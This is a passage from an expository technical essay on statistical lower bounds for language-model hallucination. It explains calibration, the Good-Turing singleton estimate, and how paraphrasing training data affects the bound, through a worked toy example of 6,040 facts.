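# Hallucination bounds based on facts seen once, and what paraphrasing the training text does to them

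## Facts seen once, calibration and paraphrased training data

Large language models sometimes produce statements that sound right but are false, called hallucinations. Researchers have proposed many causes, including errors in the training text, outdated text, and models too small for everything they have to store. Kalai and Vempala (2024) added a statistical cause in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a model whose probabilities match real frequencies must produce falsehoods at roughly the rate at which facts occur exactly once in its training text, even if that text contains no errors.

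Developers now paraphrase their training text, so a fact mentioned on only one web page may reach the model in several wordings. Whether this removes the lower bound on hallucination, as a naive count of facts that occur once would suggest, depends on why those facts are counted.

### Texts, probabilities and arbitrary facts

The theory treats a language model as a probability distribution over texts. The model assigns a probability to every string of words and generates text by sampling from the distribution. Real models work one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, but this makes no statistical difference, because the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

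A language model therefore uses the same distribution to predict text and to generate it, although these are different tasks. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. People write such sentences, so a good predictor should give them some probability. But if a model generates one by sampling, the event it describes almost certainly never happened.

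An arbitrary fact is a true piece of information that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what someone ate on Tuesday or a stranger's birthday. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Spelling and arithmetic follow rules that cover the cases missing from the training text. Models do fail on those too. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. But such failures happen because the model has learned the rule poorly, and we can't learn about them by counting rare facts. From here on, "fact" means an arbitrary fact, and the hallucination rate is the share of a model's statements that are plausible but false.

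### Calibration

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. A calibrated forecast isn't necessarily useful. Someone who announces the annual average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

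To carry the idea over to generated text, Kalai and Vempala compare two distributions. The original documents come from the source distribution, $p$, and $p(y)$ is the probability that a document states the fact $y$. The model's distribution, $g$, gives the probability of each statement it produces. The model is calibrated if, for every probability $z$ that it assigns, the average of $p(y)$ over all statements with $g(y) = z$ is also $z$.

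Miscalibration measures the departure from this. Replace each $p(y)$ by the average over its group, call the result $\bar p(y)$, and take

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|\bar p(y) - g(y)\right|,$$

which is 0 for a calibrated model and can never exceed 1. (With real models one would put nearby probabilities into a common bin, since exact ties are rare.) The formula needs a reference distribution. Here that is $p$, and a different choice can give a different verdict on the same model.

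This definition of calibration applies to facts, regardless of their wording. Kalai and Vempala chose it because a fact can be phrased in a huge number of ways, and because calibration on single tokens means little. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated on single tokens but mostly generate gibberish. However, calibration over facts is very hard to measure in a real model. The choice of definition is important here because a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the fact.

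### A small world of 6,040 facts

Suppose every source document contains exactly one fact. Forty common facts have probability 0.01 each, and 6,000 rare facts have probability 0.0001 each, so the common ones account for 0.4 of the source distribution and the rare ones for 0.6. There are also ten million plausible falsehoods that appear in no source document, such as wrong birthdays for real people and birthdays for people who don't exist.

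A developer draws 10,000 documents independently and trains a model on them. Each common fact turns up about 100 times. Each rare fact turns up once on average, but the average hides a wide spread. The chance that a particular rare fact never appears is $0.9999^{10000}$, or about 0.368. The chance that it appears exactly once is $10{,}000 \times 0.0001 \times 0.9999^{9999}$, which also comes to about 0.368. The expected counts, rounded, are these:

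| Facts | Number of facts | Documents stating them | Share of the source distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 40 | 4,000 | 0.40 |
| Rare, never appear | 2,207 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Rare, appear once | 2,207 | 2,207 | 0.22 |
| Rare, appear twice | 1,104 | 2,207 | 0.11 |
| Rare, appear three times or more | 482 | 1,585 | 0.05 |

A singleton is a fact that appears in exactly one of the original training documents. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of documents, which is 0.22 here. The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the source distribution states a fact absent from the training data. In this world it is 2,207 × 0.0001, also about 0.22.

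The agreement between those two numbers is the basis of everything that follows, and it isn't peculiar to the example.

### The Good-Turing estimate

The developer cannot compute the missing mass directly, because that requires a list of the facts that never appeared. They also cannot estimate it by measuring what fraction of the training documents state a fact absent from those documents. As Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, that fraction is always zero, however much the sample has missed.

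Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Good published the solution in 1953, using the example of a naturalist who catches animals and wants to know the chance that the next one belongs to a new species. He estimated this chance as the number of species caught exactly once divided by the number of animals caught. If we replace species with facts and animals with documents, this fraction is the singleton rate. It is called the Good-Turing estimate when it is used to estimate the missing mass.

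Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, gives a short derivation showing why facts seen once can be used to estimate the chance of meeting a fact never seen. Suppose we set aside one of the 10,000 documents at random. Its fact is missing from the other 9,999 exactly when it is a singleton, so the chance of this is the singleton rate, 2,207 in 10,000. The document set aside is an independent draw from the same source as the others, and so is the next new document. The singleton rate is therefore a fair estimate of the chance that a new document will state a fact missing from the whole collection. Statisticians call this a leave-one-out estimate.

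The argument concerns a collection of 9,999 documents, but the developer has 10,000. With $n$ documents, the expected singleton rate is $\sum_y p(y)(1-p(y))^{n-1}$ and the expected missing mass is $\sum_y p(y)(1-p(y))^{n}$. Kalai and Vempala show in an appendix that the first exceeds the second by at most $1/n$. In the small world, the excess is about 0.00002.

Chance contributes more than this bias to the gap between the singleton rate and the missing mass. Kalai and Vempala combine earlier results to show that, for any source distribution, the gap stays below $3\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 documents and 99% confidence, the bound is 0.073, which is loose because it has to hold for every distribution. A direct calculation for the small world gives a typical gap below 0.01.

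The estimate is also reasonably accurate on real language. *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Pennsylvania, tests it on transcripts of conversations. The first 100,000 words contain 2,748 words that occur once, so the estimate predicts about 2,748 new words in the next 100,000. The actual number was 2,510. Over the whole corpus of 23.7 million words, the estimate was too low by an average of about 14 new words per 100,000.

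One probable reason for that lean is that the words of a conversation are not independent draws. A speaker who mentions a carburettor once will probably mention it again soon, so a rare word that appears at all tends to appear more than once. The teaching notes illustrate this with Good's animals. The method assumes independent catches, but some animals travel in herds. If catching one wildebeest means catching forty, the naturalist will record very few species caught once and wrongly conclude that little is left to discover. In *Just Wing It*, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) studied sequences in which each draw depends on the one before it, and found that the plain Good-Turing estimate can carry a constant bias on such sequences.

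### What calibration does with the missing mass

In the small world, nothing in the training data separates the 2,207 true facts that never appeared from the ten million falsehoods. If a calibrated model gives all of these statements the same small probability, their total probability must match what the source distribution gives them, about 0.22. Only about one in 4,500 of these statements is true, so almost all of that 0.22 goes to falsehoods, and the model hallucinates in about 22% of its statements. Kalai and Vempala's theorem generalizes this reasoning, with correction terms. A model that stated only facts from its training data would never hallucinate, but its miscalibration would be at least 0.22.

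The effect on actual models depends on how many singletons their training corpora contain, which varies with the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about someone's lunch might state a fact found nowhere else, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it reports. They expect few singletons among references to books and articles, since publishers and authors advertise the same titles in many places, and they conclude that invented references must have some other cause. A larger corpus may not reduce the fraction of singletons, because in many power-law distributions a constant fraction of items appears exactly once even as the dataset grows. Developers also remove duplicates from their corpora, which increases the number of singletons.

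### Paraphrase augmentation

After removing duplicates from the training data, developers now use paraphrase augmentation, which adds rewritten versions of documents that repeat the same facts in different words. They do this because a model trained on a fact only once often can't produce it later, and varied restatements appear to help more than repeating the same text.

According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on an openly released model, the Russian technology company Yandex first rewrote a fairly small set of sources, mainly online encyclopedias, for a short additional training run on an existing model. The model's factual knowledge improved. When Yandex put the same material into a much larger corpus and trained for longer, the expected gains did not appear. Yandex attributed this to dilution, because each useful fact now made up a smaller share of the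 training text. More passes over the same text did not solve the problem. Yandex then extended the rewriting to its wider collection of factual web pages, but stopped at about 30% of them because of the cost.

The report illustrates the rewrites with a two-sentence passage about Peter I, who founded Saint Petersburg in 1703. In one version a riverboat guide tells the story to tourists, another imitates an old chronicle, and a third turns the passage into a question and answer. All three keep the date and the founder. The founding of Saint Petersburg is far from a singleton. Yandex picked pages with classifiers that detect factual content. The classifiers don't check whether a page's facts appear elsewhere, though a collection of that size presumably includes many pages whose facts appear nowhere else.

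If the developer in the small world goes further and has every singleton document rewritten several times, each of the 2,207 singletons will appear in several documents, and the enlarged corpus will contain no fact that appears only once. But the rewrites of one document all come from a single draw, like the forty wildebeest in one herd. The developer has drawn no new documents from the source, so the 2,207 facts that were absent before are still absent.

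The model may still behave differently. In simulations reported in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025), giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved the hallucination rate in some cases, while miscalibration rose. It is unclear whether the lower bound still holds for a model trained on paraphrased data and, if so, which count of singletons applies. It is also unclear whether training on a rare fact ten times, when all ten versions come from one document, removes any uncertainty or only makes it harder to detect.

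## The lower bounds and their assumptions

The small-world argument assumed a perfectly calibrated model and ignored random variation in the training data. Kalai and Vempala derive Corollary 1, an inequality that covers any learning algorithm and any amount of miscalibration, from a more technical theorem. The inequality depends on a particular way of counting facts and on several assumptions about the training documents.

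### Many wordings, one fact

Kalai and Vempala start from a large but finite set of plausible statements, most of them false. A function $f$ maps each document to the statement it expresses, or to a blank if it expresses none. Many documents can express the same statement, so the source probability $p(y)$ is the total probability of all documents that express $y$, in whatever words. The model's probability $g(y)$ is the same total under the model's distribution.

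Singletons are counted after the text has been mapped to the facts it states. Suppose one web page gives a stranger's birthday as "4 March", and an unrelated page mentions that she was born on the fourth of March. Each sentence occurs once in the corpus, but the fact occurs twice, so it isn't a singleton. Counting strings instead would be useless, because in a corpus without duplicates every document occurs once, and the singleton rate would be 1 whatever the documents were about.

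### What the training documents must be like

In Kalai and Vempala's model, which statements are true and how often people write about each of them are random. The developer then draws $n$ documents independently from the resulting distribution. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real corpora contain duplicates and that the world changes, but point out that their bound implies hallucination even under ideal conditions. This is a good reason to assume that the documents contain no errors, since errors give a model more ways to go wrong. It supports the independence assumption less well, because without independent draws the singleton rate may no longer track the missing mass.

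The bound assumes that each document contains at most one fact. Kalai and Vempala say they could allow several facts by using more notation. But they list as a limitation that models might hallucinate less when documents contain several facts, in which case the bound would not apply. Different real-world facts can also overlap. For example, if a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, it follows that she has eaten at that restaurant.

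Falsehoods must also greatly outnumber facts. Kalai and Vempala bound the ratio of facts to falsehoods by $e^{-s}$, so a large $s$ means facts are sparse. In the small world, with 6,040 facts and ten million falsehoods, the ratio is about 0.0006. For the birthdays of known people it is 1 in 364, which is high for this assumption.

The remaining assumption makes the facts arbitrary. After someone has read all the training documents, every statement absent from them must be equally likely to be true, and must have the same expected probability in the source. Kalai and Vempala call a world with both properties regular. Real facts rarely fit exactly. Anyone who has read a person's birthday knows that the other 364 dates are wrong, so those statements are less likely than other unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala therefore also prove a version in which no unseen statement may be more than $r$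 times as likely as the average one. If every fact in the small world were a different person's birthday, the 3,833 birthdays in the training data would rule out about 1.4 million of the ten million falsehoods, and $r$ would be about 1.16, which weakens the bound only slightly. In a world where each person eats the same lunch every day, $r$ would be much larger, because a few unseen statements would be very likely. But a model could learn those habits, and would probably hallucinate less as a result.

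### The bound and its terms

Write $g(H)$ for the hallucination rate, sr for the singleton rate and $\varepsilon$ for the chance of failure that we are willing to accept. Then Corollary 1 is

$$g(H) \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \mathrm{Mis}_b(g,p) \;-\; \frac{3e^{-s}}{\varepsilon} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\varepsilon)}{n}},$$

and it holds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over both the choice of facts and the draw of training documents. It makes no reference to the architecture or size of the model.

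The second term, $\mathrm{Mis}_b$, is miscalibration relative to the source distribution, measured with $b$ bins. To compute it, we sort the statements by the probability the model gives them and cut the list into $b$ bins, each holding roughly $1/b$ of the model's total probability. The rest of the calculation is as before, with $p(y)$ averaged over each bin. When $b$ is very large, this becomes the earlier definition, which grouped only statements with exactly equal model probabilities. With fewer bins, variation in $g$ within a bin also raises the score. With a single bin, only a model that gives every statement the same probability scores 0. The bound holds for any number of bins, and more generally for any grouping that depends on the model but not on the unknown source distribution.

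The third term accounts for the chance that the model invents something that happens to be true, and the fourth for the error of the Good-Turing estimate. In the small world, with a 10% chance of failure, they are about 0.018 and 0.050. Since the singleton rate is 0.22, a calibrated model must then hallucinate in at least 15% of its statements. With a 1% chance of failure, the two terms grow to 0.18 and 0.06, and the bound guarantees nothing in a world this small. With a billion documents, the fourth term is about 0.0002 even with a 1% chance of failure, and the third is tiny for kinds of statement that have very many false versions, such as references.

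Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound applies separately to each kind of fact, with slightly larger correction terms. A model's lower bound on hallucination can therefore be high for facts about lunches and low for references, even when both come from the same corpus.

### Where the terms come from

The proof takes the training documents, and therefore the model, as given, and treats the truth of the unseen statements as still undecided. As in the small world, a calibrated model must give them a total probability close to the missing mass. (If a bin mixes seen and unseen statements, averaging can shift some probability onto the seen ones, but under the regularity assumption the expected shift is tiny.)

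The model can distribute this probability over the unseen statements in any way, but each unseen statement is equally likely to be true, so the expected amount that lands on true ones is at most the ratio of facts to unseen statements. The rest lands on falsehoods, so the hallucination rate is at least the missing mass minus miscalibration and a small correction. Kalai and Vempala replace the missing mass with the singleton rate only after this step.

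So singletons appear only in the last step, as a measuring instrument. What forces a calibrated model to hallucinate is the missing mass.

Kalai and Vempala give an example that shows why it is hard to replace the calibration assumption with predictive accuracy, which is what developers train for. They modify an ordinary language model so that 99% of the time it outputs only the word "yay". The modified model hallucinates in less than 1% of its outputs. Its log-loss, the usual penalty for giving real text a low probability, rises by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is very little for a long document. But the model is badly miscalibrated, because far fewer than 99% of real documents consist only of "yay".

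### Prompts and abstention

Corollary 1 applies to a model that produces statements unprompted. In practice, people ask questions, and a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to cover prompts and refusals to answer.

In the version by Kalai and colleagues, prompts come from a fixed distribution. Each prompt has a set of possible answers, and exactly one is right. The right answer is drawn uniformly at random, independently of the other prompts. The source gives this answer with a fixed probability that can differ between prompts, and otherwise abstains with "I don't know". A singleton is now a prompt that occurs exactly once with an actual answer among the $N$ training examples, and the singleton rate is the number of such prompts divided by $N$. Kalai and colleagues assume that each fact can be written in only one way, so counting facts is the same as counting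 strings. They expect more hallucination, if anything, where a fact has several wordings.

They also need much less calibration. For birthdays, the calibration gap $\delta$ is the difference between how often the model's own answers have a model probability above 1/364 (one over the number of wrong dates) and how often answers from the source do. (In Kalai and Vempala's paper, $\delta$ is the chance of failure, written $\varepsilon$ above.) A model can have a zero gap at this threshold and still be miscalibrated at others.

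Let err be the share of responses that are wrong, and let $|E_c|$ be the number of wrong answers to prompt $c$. The lower bound in their Theorem 2 is

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta,$$

and it holds with probability at least 99%, for any learning algorithm.

For birthdays, Theorem 2 improves on Corollary 1 when the number of examples is large. At 99% confidence, the term for lucky guesses in Corollary 1 is 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods, or 300/364, which leaves almost nothing of the bound. The corresponding term in Theorem 2 is 2/364, or about 0.005. It is smaller because Theorem 2 assumes that the right answers are independent across prompts, so the luck averages out, whereas Kalai and Vempala had to allow for a model's guesses all being correct at once. However, Theorem 2 has a larger sampling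 term, which is 0.90 for 10,000 examples, making the bound useless, and about 0.005 for a billion.

The proof uses the model as a classifier that accepts an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above the threshold. Half of the test cases are true answers and half are randomly chosen wrong ones. For a prompt with no answer in the training data, we can treat the right answer as still undecided when training ends. The classifier's expected error is then one half whether it accepts all 365 dates and is wrong about every false one, rejects them all and is wrong about the true one, or accepts only some. Kalai and colleagues then show that a model's rate of wrong answers is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, less $\delta$ and the small term for lucky guesses. Twice one half is 1, so the whole missing mass counts toward the bound.

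Kalai and colleagues argue that training should make $\delta$ small in a real model. Suppose the probability of every answer above the threshold is multiplied by a common factor, and all the probabilities are then rescaled so that they again total 1. As the factor moves away from 1, the log-loss initially changes at a rate whose size is exactly $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, an adjustment of this kind would improve the model's predictions, so a training process flexible enough to find such adjustments should end with a small $\delta$. As evidence, they reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, although the chart covers only multiple-choice questions.

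A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never errs, so it must have a large gap. Its gap equals the share of prompts that the source answers, because the model always abstains and the source abstains only some of the time. A model calibrated to ordinary text can abstain only about as often as people do in writing. People rarely do, since someone who doesn't know a stranger's birthday usually doesn't write about it. This is why the bound applies to base models, which come straight out of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. In a summary for OpenAI, they reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

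### A calibrated model that gets every singleton right

In the introduction to the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The theorem doesn't imply that the model hallucinates on the same birthdays it saw once, although the example is easy to misread that way. The other half of Theorem 2 shows that this conclusion can't follow from the theorem.

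That half describes an algorithm which learns from the training data as follows. If a prompt appeared with an answer, even once, the algorithm memorizes the answer and gives it whenever it doesn't abstain. If a prompt never appeared with an answer, the algorithm abstains as often as the source would and otherwise picks one of the possible answers at random. Its calibration gap is zero. With probability at least 99%, its error rate satisfies

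$$\mathrm{err} \;\le\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{\mathrm{sr}}{\max_c |E_c| + 1} \;+\; \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

For birthdays, with a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, this comes to just under 20.0%, close to the lower bound of 18.9% for any model with a zero gap. Yet the algorithm never gives a wrong answer about a person whose birthday it has seen even once, so all of its errors concern people whose birthdays were absent from the training data.

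The 20% therefore describes two separate sets of birthdays. The birthdays that appeared once can be counted, while the errors come from those that never appeared. The Good-Turing estimate implies that the two sets have about the same weight. A real model may well fail to recall a fact it saw only once, but that failure of learning would add to the errors the bound requires.

The phrase "20% of birthday facts" can also mislead because the singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. In the small world, singletons make up 58% of the distinct facts in the training data but 22% of the documents, and only the 22% figure estimates the missing mass.

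Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang published a later version of the paper in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The result is now Theorem 3 in the supplementary proofs, with both bounds and the algorithm unchanged. The proof also shows that the algorithm has no calibration gap at any probability threshold. For an unseen prompt, it gives every possible answer the same probability, so either all the answers are above the threshold or none are, and their total probability matches the source. An algorithm can therefore have zero error on singletons and still meet a much stricter standard of calibration than the lower bound requires.

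Kalai and Vempala had already given a cruder algorithm of the same kind for unprompted statements. It spreads a probability equal to the singleton rate evenly over everything it hasn't seen, and the remainder evenly over everything it has. In the small world, each of the 3,833 facts in the training data would get a probability of about 0.0002, including the forty common facts, whose true probability is 0.01. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that no one would want this as a language model. But its total probability for seen facts is about right, so it is almost calibrated, and it hallucinates at a rate of 0.22. They use it to show that no lower bound for calibrated models in general can be substantially higher than the singleton rate.

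### The reciting model

A reciting model only repeats facts from its training data, in proportion to how often they occur there. It never hallucinates, so the bound can hold only if the model's miscalibration is large enough to cancel the singleton rate.

To find its miscalibration relative to the source distribution in the small world, we group statements by the exact probability that the model gives them and compare totals:

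| Statements | Total probability in the reciting model | Total probability in the source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Rare facts seen once | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Rare facts seen twice | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Rare facts seen three times or more | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Everything unseen | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Half the sum of the differences is 0.22. (The table assumes that every common fact appears exactly 100 times. In a real draw the counts would vary, which would add one to two percentage points.) The lower bound in Corollary 1 is then 0.22 − 0.22, minus the correction terms, so a hallucination rate of 0 satisfies it. The model avoids hallucination by giving no probability to facts that make up 22% of the source. It gives that probability instead to rare facts that happened to appear more than once. The singletons have exactly the right probability,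 but only because, in this small world, a rare fact's probability is one in 10,000 and there are 10,000 documents.

The gap $\delta$ is the same. Without prompts, Kalai and colleagues set the probability threshold at one over the total number of falsehoods, which here is one in ten million. The reciting model gives every fact in the training data a probability above this threshold and gives everything else a probability of zero. All of the model's statements are therefore above the threshold, but only 78% of new documents from the source are, so $\delta$ is 0.22.

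This example also shows a limit to the argument that training makes $\delta$ small. The argument uses the average log-loss over the source distribution, but a developer computes the loss on a sample. The reciting model has the lowest loss that any distribution over facts can have on its 10,000 training documents, but its loss on new documents is infinite because it gives 22% of them a probability of zero. The argument holds only if training improves predictions of text that the model hasn't seen, as developers generally intend.

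The same applies to measuring the gap. Kalai and colleagues suggest that an auditor could estimate $\delta$ by comparing how many training examples and how many samples from the model are above the threshold. For the reciting model, all the examples and samples would be above it, so the auditor would find no gap. To detect the gap of 0.22, the auditor has to use documents that the developer kept out of training.

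### Innovation

The reciting model hallucinates less than the singleton rate because it never says anything new. Das and Srivastava (2026) turn this observation into a theorem in *Innovation*. They define the innovation rate $g(U)$ as the probability that a model gives to $U$, the set of statements absent from its training data. They keep the assumptions that facts are sparse and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, but drop the calibration assumption.

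The hallucination rate can't exceed the innovation rate, because the training data contain no falsehoods and so any falsehood a model states is absent from them. For the other direction, let $K$ be the largest possible number of facts. At most $K$ unseen statements are true, and all are equally likely to be, so each is true with probability at most $K/|U|$. Theorem 3.3 follows. If a model gives positive probability to an unseen statement, that statement is false with probability at least $1-K/|U|$, so with at least that probability the model hallucinates at some positive rate. In the small world this bound is 99.94%.

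Theorem 4.1 is about the size of that rate. On average, at most a fraction $K/|U|$ of the innovation rate can land on true statements. A standard inequality due to Markov limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, and it gives

$$g(H) \;\ge\; g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\varepsilon\,|U|}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. In the small world, with $\varepsilon$ at 5%, at least 98.8% of the model's innovation must be hallucination. A model might try to do better by putting most of its innovation on a few unseen statements, but it has no way to pick true ones, so it would almost certainly pick falsehoods.

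Corollary 1 combines how often a model makes unseen statements with how often those statements are false. Under these assumptions, the unseen statements a model makes are nearly always false, whether or not it is calibrated. Calibration affects only how often the model makes them, because a calibrated model must give unseen statements about as much probability as the source does.

Das and Srivastava have much less success getting from innovation back to the missing mass. Without assuming that unseen statements have equal expected probabilities in the source, they can show only that a calibrated model's innovation rate is at least the missing mass divided by $K+1$. In the small world that is 0.22 divided by 6,041, or about 0.00004. Kalai and Vempala's result without that assumption has a correction term that grows with the number of documents, which makes the result useless in the small world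 beyond about 1,650 documents. So the claim that a calibrated model hallucinates at about the rate of the missing mass, rather than just at some rate, depends heavily on equal expected probabilities. That assumption seems reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but it is harder to accept when a reader could guess which unseen facts people are likely to write about.

The innovation rate is practical because it depends only on the model and its training data, so a developer doesn't need to know the source. Das and Srivastava tried it on simple models that predict each word from the previous few, trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. They counted a generated text as innovative if it didn't occur in the training data, and as a hallucination if a judge decided it wasn't a plausible review. They labelled about 900 texts by hand and also used four language models as judges. For every judge, the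 hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate.

However, this experiment compares strings, and a plausible review isn't the same as a true fact. A model that correctly restates a training fact in new words counts as innovating under this comparison, even though it states no new fact. The theorems would apply to such a model only if the developer first mapped every output to the fact it states, as $f$ does, and checked whether that fact was in the training data in any wording.

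## What happens to the bound when singletons are paraphrased

Corollary 1 and Theorem 2 hold for any learning algorithm, including one that shuffles the documents, throws half of them away, or has another model rewrite them before it fits a model to them. Paraphrasing the documents and then training on the paraphrases is therefore a learning algorithm whose input is the original documents, and both bounds apply to it with the singleton rate of those originals. This is an inference from the theorems, since neither Kalai and Vempala nor Kalai and colleagues discuss paraphrasing.

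### Rewriting as a step of the algorithm

Suppose the developer in the small world has a language model write four paraphrases of each of the 2,207 singleton documents, and keeps the originals. The corpus grows from 10,000 documents to 18,828. If $R$ is the rewriting step and $T$ is the training step, the whole procedure is

$$A(x_1,\dots,x_n) = T\big(R(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big).$$

$A$ takes $n$ documents from the source and returns a distribution over texts, which is all that Corollary 1 requires of an algorithm. The bound holds even though the rewriting model picks its words partly at random. If we fix its random choices in advance, $A$ is a deterministic function of the documents, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Since this is true for any fixed choices, it is also true when the choices are random.

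Each step of the proof also holds for the paraphrased text. The rewrites depend only on the documents, so they add no information about which unseen statements are true. All five versions of a page that gives a stranger's birthday state the same fact, so paraphrasing doesn't shrink the set of unseen statements either. A model calibrated to the source must still give that set a probability of about 0.22, and nearly all of that probability still goes to false statements.

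Das and Srivastava restate Kalai and Vempala's bound in a form that makes this easier to see, because it contains no count of singletons:

$$g(H) \;\ge\; p(U) \;-\; \mathrm{Mis}(g,p) \;-\; \frac{2K}{\varepsilon\,|U|}.$$

Here $p(U)$ is the missing mass, $K$ is the largest possible number of facts and $|U|$ is the number of unseen statements. Paraphrasing changes none of these. It can change only the model $g$, and with it the miscalibration. In the small world, the hallucination rate and the miscalibration therefore add up to at least 0.21 with probability at least 90%, however many paraphrases the developer adds. If the bound holds and the new model hallucinates in 10% of its statements, its miscalibration relative to the source is at least 0.11.

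A model's hallucination rate can also start well above this minimum. If a model hallucinates in 35% of its statements because it recalls rare facts badly, training on paraphrases might lower that rate to 25% without making the model less calibrated.

In Corollary 1, the singleton rate stays at 0.22 and the $n$ in the sampling term stays at 10,000, so the 8,828 rewrites don't make the Good-Turing estimate any more accurate. The assumptions about training documents apply only to the originals. The rewrites are not independent, and some may contain mistakes, but the bound still holds because it also covers algorithms that handle their data badly.

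The same reasoning applies to Theorem 2, although Kalai and colleagues assume each fact has only one wording. The algorithm can paraphrase the questions and answers for training and then convert the model's answers back to the standard format.

Published work on the bound already counts facts in a way that fits this argument. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) defines statements by their meaning, so paraphrases count as the same statement. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns) repeats some training examples but keeps the singleton rate at its value from before the repetition, and attributes the change in hallucination to miscalibration. Miao and Kearns repeat the examples without rewording them, but the count of facts would be the same if they had reworded them.

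### Three counts of one corpus

A developer who has only the augmented corpus may count singletons there. After the targeted rewriting, every former singleton appears five times, so the count is zero. Corollary 1's lower bound on the hallucination rate is then zero minus some positive terms. No rate can be negative, so the bound holds for every model, and the developer learns nothing about this one. It would be a mistake to conclude from the bound that nothing forces this model to hallucinate.

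We can use the leave-one-out argument to see where the estimate goes wrong. If we set aside one of the 18,828 documents at random, its fact always appears in another document. The count is therefore accurate for another document from the same pile, which would contain nothing new. But the missing mass is the probability that the next document from the source contains a new fact, and the rewrites add no information about that probability.

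The error is clearest when the corpus is a single document. *Forking* (2026), which applies the Good-Turing estimate to the words that can follow a given context, notes that the singleton rate after one draw is always 1. In the small world that estimate is nearly right, since one document leaves at least 99% of the source unseen. If the developer rewrites the document four times, the singleton count falls to zero, which wrongly implies that the document covered the whole source.

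Counting strings leads to the opposite error. Suppose each fact in the original corpus has one standard wording, so counting strings and counting facts give the same result there. Each of the 8,828 rewrites is then a new string that occurs once. Adding the 2,207 original singleton documents gives 11,035 strings that occur once.

| What the developer counts | Documents | Singletons | Singleton rate | Actual missing mass |
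|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the original corpus | 10,000 | 2,207 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Facts in the augmented corpus | 18,828 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Strings in the augmented corpus | 18,828 | 11,035 | 0.59 | 0.22 |

The rate of 0.59 estimates how often a new document will be a new string, which happens often when the process keeps rewording things. But a new string that restates a known fact is far more likely to be true than a random unseen string, so Kalai and Vempala's regularity assumption fails for strings. We therefore can't conclude that a calibrated model hallucinates 59% of the time.

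Kalai and Vempala's crude algorithm spreads a probability equal to the singleton rate over all unseen statements, so its behavior depends on how singletons are counted, even when the corpus contains the same facts. With the original count, it hallucinates at a rate of 0.22 and is almost calibrated. With the augmented count of zero, it gives unseen statements no probability, so it never hallucinates, but its miscalibration rises to 0.22, as the bound requires. With the string count, it hallucinates at a rate of 0.59, far more than necessary.

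A developer who gets only one of the two terms right can end up with a false bound, which is worse than an uninformative one. Suppose they keep the original singleton rate of 0.22 but measure miscalibration against the augmented corpus. A model that recites that corpus matches its frequencies perfectly, so the formula implies that it hallucinates, but it never does. Its miscalibration relative to the source is at least 0.22, as it is for any model that only recites.

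Even without paraphrasing, this problem affects a formula that Miao and Kearns derive for cases where the source is unknown. They replace miscalibration with a term that compares the model's probabilities, bin by bin, with frequencies in the training sample. For the reciting model this term is zero. In the small world their formula would then guarantee with 90% confidence that the hallucination rate is above 10%, while the actual rate is zero. Their correction for sampling error would be valid if the bins didn't depend on the sample, but the bins come from the model, which is trained on the sample. Held-out documents would avoid this too, provided they are new documents from the source and not paraphrases of training documents.

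The simplest way to avoid all these errors is to count singletons before paraphrasing the corpus. A developer who no longer has the original corpus needs a way to reconstruct the source-level count, the number of independent original documents that state each fact.

### Which documents the developer rewrites

We can compare three policies in the small world, each with four rewrites per chosen document. Uniform augmentation rewrites every document, and targeted augmentation rewrites only documents about singletons. The third policy rewrites only documents about common facts, which a developer might choose because they come from popular pages.

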